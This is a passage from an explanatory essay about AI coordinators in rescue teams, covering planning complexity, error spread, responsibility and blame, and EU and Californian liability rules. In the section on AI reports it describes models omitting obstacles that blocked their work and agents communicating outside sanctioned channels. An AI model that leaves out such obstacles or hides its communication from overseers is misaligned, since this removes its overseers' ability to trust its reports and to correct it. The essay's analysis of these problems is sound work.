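Even with the right explanations and a good model of people, the calculation may be too large to finish. If each belief is yes or no, the state of one room and the beliefs of three team members about it give $2^4=16$ combinations. Adding the six beliefs of the form "Ana thinks that Ben thinks" gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Another layer adds 12 beliefs and brings the total to $2^{22}$, or about four million.

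Reasoning about what teammates know about each other's knowledge doesn't always have a natural place to stop. Suppose Ben reports that room 2 is done over a radio that sometimes loses messages. If Ana's confirmation reaches him, he knows that she knows. But she doesn't know it arrived until he confirms that too. Each message adds another layer, but the news never becomes common knowledge.

Layers of knowledge also grow without limit in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (2011). In that paper, Bolander and Andersen prove that no algorithm can decide, for every problem with several agents, whether any plan would bring about the desired facts and knowledge. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop.

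The proof represents the computer's memory as a row of possible worlds, one for each memory cell. Each pair of neighbouring worlds is indistinguishable to one of two agents, and the agents alternate along the row, which keeps the cells in order. Each action changes the row as one step of the program would change the memory, and the goal is a row in which the program has stopped. A plan therefore exists only if the program eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists would solve the halting problem.

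A thorough search will eventually find a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and the coordinator can't tell whether it just needs more time. Bolander and Andersen expect practical systems to use a time limit.

Simplifying the actions doesn't necessarily help. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, proved that the problem remains undecidable with two agents and actions that change only beliefs. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proved that it is still undecidable even if the conditions for taking such actions involve only one layer of belief, such as "Ana thinks the door is open".

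Epistemic planning becomes decidable if the conditions for taking an action involve only facts, such as "the door is open". *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that it is easier still if the actions are limited to certain public and private announcements, though large cases may take a very long time. A coordinator that sends simple messages may be close to this easier case. It can still aim to change what Ana believes, as long as its ability to send a message doesn't depend on her beliefs. Other systems, such as EPike, limit how far they look ahead but can still be slow.

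Planning for people who can't share what they see is hard even if nobody tracks nested beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben will each make five yes-or-no decisions, and each gets one of two possible observations before every decision after the first. Instructions for one of them have to cover 31 situations, so there are about two billion possible sets of instructions for each and about $4.6\times10^{18}$ pairs. The planner can't choose Ana's instructions separately from Ben's, because her best action depends on what he will do after seeing things she can't see.

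Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000, that no algorithm can solve every case of this kind of planning in polynomial time when there are two or more agents. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. If all the agents have the same information, they can plan as one, and the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Known exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time, which is still slow but much faster.

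This is a good argument for a coordinator that collects everyone's observations and passes on the important ones. It won't find the best plan for a large team, but it may not need to. However, a coordinator that ignores unlikely situations or deeper beliefs to save time may leave out the explanation it needs.

### What AI members leave out of their reports

A coordinator can read a log of an AI teammate's commands and messages, which may make the AI seem easier to follow than Ana. But the log can be very long, so people in the middle of a rescue will often rely on the AI's own summary. That summary may leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true.

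OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the problem.

Such omissions make an AI teammate's silence less informative. Joint intentions theory relies on members telling each other when part of the task is impossible. Suppose an AI has to review camera footage of five rooms, and there is a 10% chance that the footage of room 2 is missing. If the AI would mention missing footage 95% of the time, there is a 0.6% chance that the footage was missing when its report doesn't mention a problem. If it would mention it only 60% of the time, the chance is 4.3%.

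A coordinator can ask an AI teammate which rooms it could not check, then compare the answer with the log. If the log shows that the AI never opened the footage of room 2, its report is no evidence that the room is empty. The coordinator should preferably run on a different model from the teammate, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Even a careful check of the official logs can miss something. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI agents had communicated outside the sanctioned channels.

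### How a coordinator's mistake spreads

If Ana is wrong about room 2, Ben may correct her, but if the coordinator wrongly tells everyone that the room is clear, there may be nobody left to disagree. Suppose three members would each be wrong about the room 10% of the time, independently. All three would be wrong in one mission in a thousand. If they instead all believe a coordinator that is wrong 5% of the time, each member is right more often, but all three are wrong in one mission in 20, which is 50 times as often.

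*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes a simulation in which five AI agents received the same false claim at the same moment, about a production lot that had never existed. In one version, the agents accepted claims only from sources they trusted. They trusted this source, so all five accepted the claim in every run and remained wrong for the whole simulated week. The error led to more than 800 refused actions per run. Agents without this filter did about as badly, because the filter checked only whether an agent trusted the source, not whether the claim was true.

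This experiment doesn't show how a false message would spread among people, who might notice the error sooner. Ana, for example, could open the door of room 2 and look. But she might not think to, since Marcoccia and colleagues found in their experiments that people with AI advice rarely admitted they didn't know.

The coordinator can also mistake repetitions of its own message for new evidence. Suppose it is 80% sure that room 2 is clear and tells Ana, who tells Ben. Both later report that the room is clear, although nobody has looked inside since the coordinator sent its message. If the coordinator treats their reports as independent and each as strong as its original evidence, its odds rise from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1, or about 98%.

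To avoid this, the coordinator can record where each claim came from and ask people whether they saw something themselves or heard it from someone else. When a mistake could be serious, the coordinator can have one member check the room before it tells the others the room is clear. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the same record shows who needs a correction, including people who heard it from Ana rather than the coordinator.

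## Who is accountable when an AI coordinator is wrong?

Suppose a coordinator tells Ana that room 2 is clear. Smoke has hidden most of the room from its camera, but the message doesn't mention this. Ana relies on the message and walks past, and a man behind an overturned desk dies before anyone finds him. Four parties might have to answer for his death:

- the developer, which built and tested the coordinator;
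- the rescue service, which chose to use it;
- the supervisor at the command post, who could see its messages and cancel them;
- Ana, who could have opened the door.

Each party can blame another. The developer may have warned that smoke makes the coordinator less accurate, and Ana may have followed her training. "Answering" for the error can also mean explaining what happened, accepting blame, paying compensation or preventing a repeat, and these may fall to different parties.

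### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this fails for machines that learn, because neither party can predict, even in principle, how such machines will behave, and it would be wrong to hold people responsible for what they couldn't predict. He thinks society can't realistically give up these machines, so it faces harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

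The argument fits some coordinators better than others. An investigator could trace some of TARS's mistakes to something missing from its designers' list of possible beliefs, but nobody writes down in advance what a language model will infer from a radio message.

A developer can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting the particular error. The coordinator's developer knew that smoke can hide a room, and could have made the coordinator report how much of the room it had seen. Similarly, whoever sets TARS's risk limit at 10% accepts that some missions will fail, without knowing which.

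Others reply that too many parties are responsible, rather than too few. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem as "responsibility abundance" in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In Ana's case, all four parties could have prevented the death, which makes it hard to single one out.

A legislature can also decide in advance who pays, for example by making manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. This helps the man's family financially, but they may also want someone to explain the mistake and accept blame for it.

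### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Naughton, in *Moral crumple zones*, cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car as examples.

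Ana is in a similar position. She was the last person who could have found the man, but she couldn't see the smoky camera image or how confident the coordinator was. The supervisor could be too. If messages reached him every few seconds, he had no time to check them, yet the log would record that he let this one through.

Nyilasy and colleagues tested how people assign responsibility in four online studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nothing showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the responsibility of one human member, either themselves or another employee, from 0 to 100.

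| Whose responsibility, and for what | AI colleague | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Own, discrimination (study 1) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Another employee's, serious harm (study 2) | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Another employee's, minor harm (study 2) | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Own, irresponsible lending (study 3) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Another employee's, discrimination (study 4) | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Own, discrimination (study 4) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

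Participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the colleague was an AI. They even assigned more to themselves, although they had done nothing wrong in the story. The researchers think this is because participants saw the AI as less autonomous. Whether participants thought it had a mind did not explain the difference.

The studies were not preregistered, and judging an imagined loan is very different from judging a real death. The studies also presented the AI as a teammate doing the same work. A coordinator gives directions, so people might think Ana had less autonomy and blame her less, or they might blame the supervisor more. Views may also change as AI improves. In a 2019 paper described in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Bigman and colleagues predict that as robots become more autonomous, people will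 see them as more responsible. That could spare Ana some blame, but it could draw attention away from the developer.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure how far an outcome depended on one party's act. If the act was a cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. If the act wasn't a cause, the degree is 0. For example, when a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes is decisive and has degree 1. When she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has degree 1/6.

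Assume that Ana skips room 2 if anyone tells her it is clear, and otherwise searches it and finds the man in time. The coordinator's degree then depends on what the supervisor did:

- If only the coordinator sent the false message, nothing else has to change for its message to be decisive. Its degree is 1.
- If the supervisor independently sent the same message, and either would have been enough, one message has to disappear before the other is decisive. Each has degree 1/2.
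- If the supervisor was only repeating the coordinator, removing the coordinator's message removes both. The coordinator has degree 1 and the supervisor 1/2.

The degrees are not shares of a total, as the last case shows. Ana's decision to walk past also has degree 1 in the first case, because she would have found the man if she had opened the door. The rescue service's decision to use the coordinator has degree 1 too if Ana would otherwise have searched the room. A court therefore can't use the measure to divide compensation among them.

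The result also depends on how the investigator describes the events. If Ana acts on the coordinator's message before the supervisor's independent message arrives, the supervisor's message has a degree of responsibility of 0, because it didn't cause her to leave. The coordinator's degree is 1/2 if the investigator assumes that she would have followed the supervisor's message instead. It is 1 if the investigator also allows a hypothetical case where the supervisor's message arrives but has no effect. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice with two children throwing rocks at a bottle, and suggest excluding unreasonable hypotheticals.

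Degrees of responsibility can be misleading when several copies of the same AI are involved. If three copies each told Ana that the room was clear, each message would have a degree of 1/3, even though three copies misled by the same smoky image would be little safer than one. An investigation should also consider what the copies had in common. If a clear image would have corrected all three, the smoky image has a degree of 1.

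### Blame and what people knew

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected her act to have, given what she believed beforehand:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_s P(s)\,r(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability she gave to situation $s$ before acting, and $r(s)$ is the degree of responsibility her act would have in that situation. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. None of them knew who had it, so if each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has blame 1/10.

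Suppose the supervisor is deciding whether to send his own message that room 2 is clear. He thinks there is a 90% chance that it is empty. He gives an 8% chance that someone is inside and Ana will skip the room only because of his message, and a 2% chance that someone is inside and the coordinator's message would be enough without his. His blame is

$$0.08\times1+0.02\times\tfrac12=0.09$$

If he had looked at the camera image, he would have seen the smoke. Suppose the two dangerous possibilities would then have had probabilities of 40% and 10%. His blame based on what he should have known is $0.40+0.05=0.45$, or five times as much. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for a patient's death may be zero given what he believed, but high given what he should have known. A lawyer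 would argue in court for the second standard.

Neither number determines legal liability. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral judgements. A court may also have to decide whether someone had a duty to the victim, what a reasonable person would have done, and whether a statute makes a party pay even without fault. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. If Ana's service trained her to follow such messages, people may see the false message as the cause and her reliance on it as routine.

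### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and its deployer, which uses it. Here the provider is the developer and the deployer is the rescue service. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces both definitions in a marked-up copy of the Act. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes or developed only for scientific research, so it wouldn't cover an army's coordinator or a laboratory experiment in Minecraft.

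Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. It also lists AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A coordinator that decides which crew goes to which building would clearly be covered. One that guides a crew already inside might not be dispatching anyone, so its status would depend more on the rules about workers.

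Draft examples from the European Commission suggest which systems count as high-risk. A scheduling system that gives the most important shifts to the best performers is high-risk, as is one that distributes a law firm's cases according to each lawyer's past behaviour. A system that suggests busy areas to food couriers is not, because couriers can ignore it without penalty and there is no record of who does. By this reasoning, a coordinator that sends the nearest person to room 2 is probably not high-risk, but one that chooses Ben because Ana has often ignored its messages probably is.

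DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision, provided its output heavily influences how the organisation evaluates workers. The EU AI Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Profiling includes automated processing of personal data to predict someone's behaviour, reliability or movements, which is much of what these coordinators do. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

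The high-risk rules were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which would include many rescue services' AI coordinators, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

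Once the rules apply, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* will require the rescue service to:

- appoint human overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the authorities if it seems to present a serious risk;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

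The man's death could count as a serious incident, since the definition includes deaths indirectly caused by an AI malfunction. The oversight rule could also prevent a moral crumple zone, because a supervisor with no time to read the messages lacks the support he needs. However, Yusifli argues that the Act's approach, based on product safety, doesn't adequately address the unequal power between employer and worker.

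### Inferring emotions and intentions at work

Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could affect a coordinator that looks for fear or frustration in Ana's face or voice.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers them.

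If the Commission is right, a coordinator that uses a warehouse worker's posture and movements to infer where she means to go could be illegal when its only purpose is to speed up the work. The same system might qualify for the safety exception in a rescue. The law firm CMS lists posture, body movements and typing patterns as possible biometric data. A coordinator that reads only written messages would be outside the ban, since CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives inferring emotions from text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover. The ban also doesn't cover detecting fatigue or pain.

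The ban probably doesn't cover false-belief tracking itself, because "Ana thinks Ben has searched room 2" describes a belief, not an emotion or intention. But a system that tracks beliefs often infers intentions too, so its developer can't safely rely on this distinction.

### Platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules for businesses, such as delivery apps, that organise people's work through automated systems. It bars these businesses from processing personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, and it requires human oversight of automated decisions. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

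The directive applies to digital labour platforms, so it could cover a coordinator that directs couriers for a delivery app, but not one for an ordinary fire service. The delivery coordinator couldn't listen to couriers' private conversations to work out what they believed, and a court might have to decide whether a belief is part of someone's "psychological state".

### Who pays compensation

The AI Act doesn't determine whether the man's family receives compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so a negligence claim against the rescue service or its supervisor would depend mainly on national law.

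A claim against the developer could use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would have to show that the coordinator was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

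The developer might argue that a wrong message is only information, and the directive's introduction says information is not a product. The family could reply that the defect was in the software, which reported that a room was clear when it had information about only part of the room. If the court agreed, the supervisor's mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the family. A developer whose degree of responsibility was 1/2 could therefore still have to pay in full, although it might recover some of the money from others.

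California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, directly addresses the responsibility gap. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would apply to a coordinator in a Californian rescue, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The developer could still argue that the message didn't cause the death, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault.

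### What to record

All of these inquiries need a record of what the coordinator did. A list of its messages would show that it told Ana the room was clear, but not that it had seen only a third of the floor. An organisation should record at least the following, shown here with invented entries.

| Question | Entry for room 2 |
|---|---|
| What did the coordinator infer? | Room empty, probability 0.93; Ana thinks Ben has searched it, probability 0.70 |
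| On what evidence? | Camera 4 from 10:12 to 10:14, with a third of the floor visible; nobody had reported going in |
| What did it send? | "Room 2 is clear", to Ana and the supervisor at 10:15 |
| Who could refuse? | Ana could ignore the message; the supervisor had four seconds to cancel it |
| Who did? | Nobody |

The entry on evidence shows that the coordinator should have reported its limited view, which suggests that the developer is accountable. The supervisor had little real control with only four seconds, which suggests that whoever designed the procedure is also accountable. The record should also identify the software version, its settings and the person who approved them, because an update could make it impossible to reproduce the mistake.

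The coordinator has to make these entries at the time, because an investigator can't rely on a language model's later explanation of its message.

The organisation should keep records of a serious incident for longer than the six months in Article 26, since the man's family would normally have three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive. When a task ends, the organisation may want to delete routine estimates of what people believed, but it may have to keep them for six months if they form part of a high-risk system's logs.

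Recording refusals is the hardest part. Without a record, nobody can tell whether Ana was really free to ignore the coordinator, or whether people who ignored it were usually right. But the Commission's courier example was outside the high-risk category partly because it had no register of refusals, so an organisation that keeps one should expect closer regulation. It should also keep the register out of performance reviews and the coordinator's future assignments. If Ana expects a refusal to count against her, she is less likely to open the door and check.
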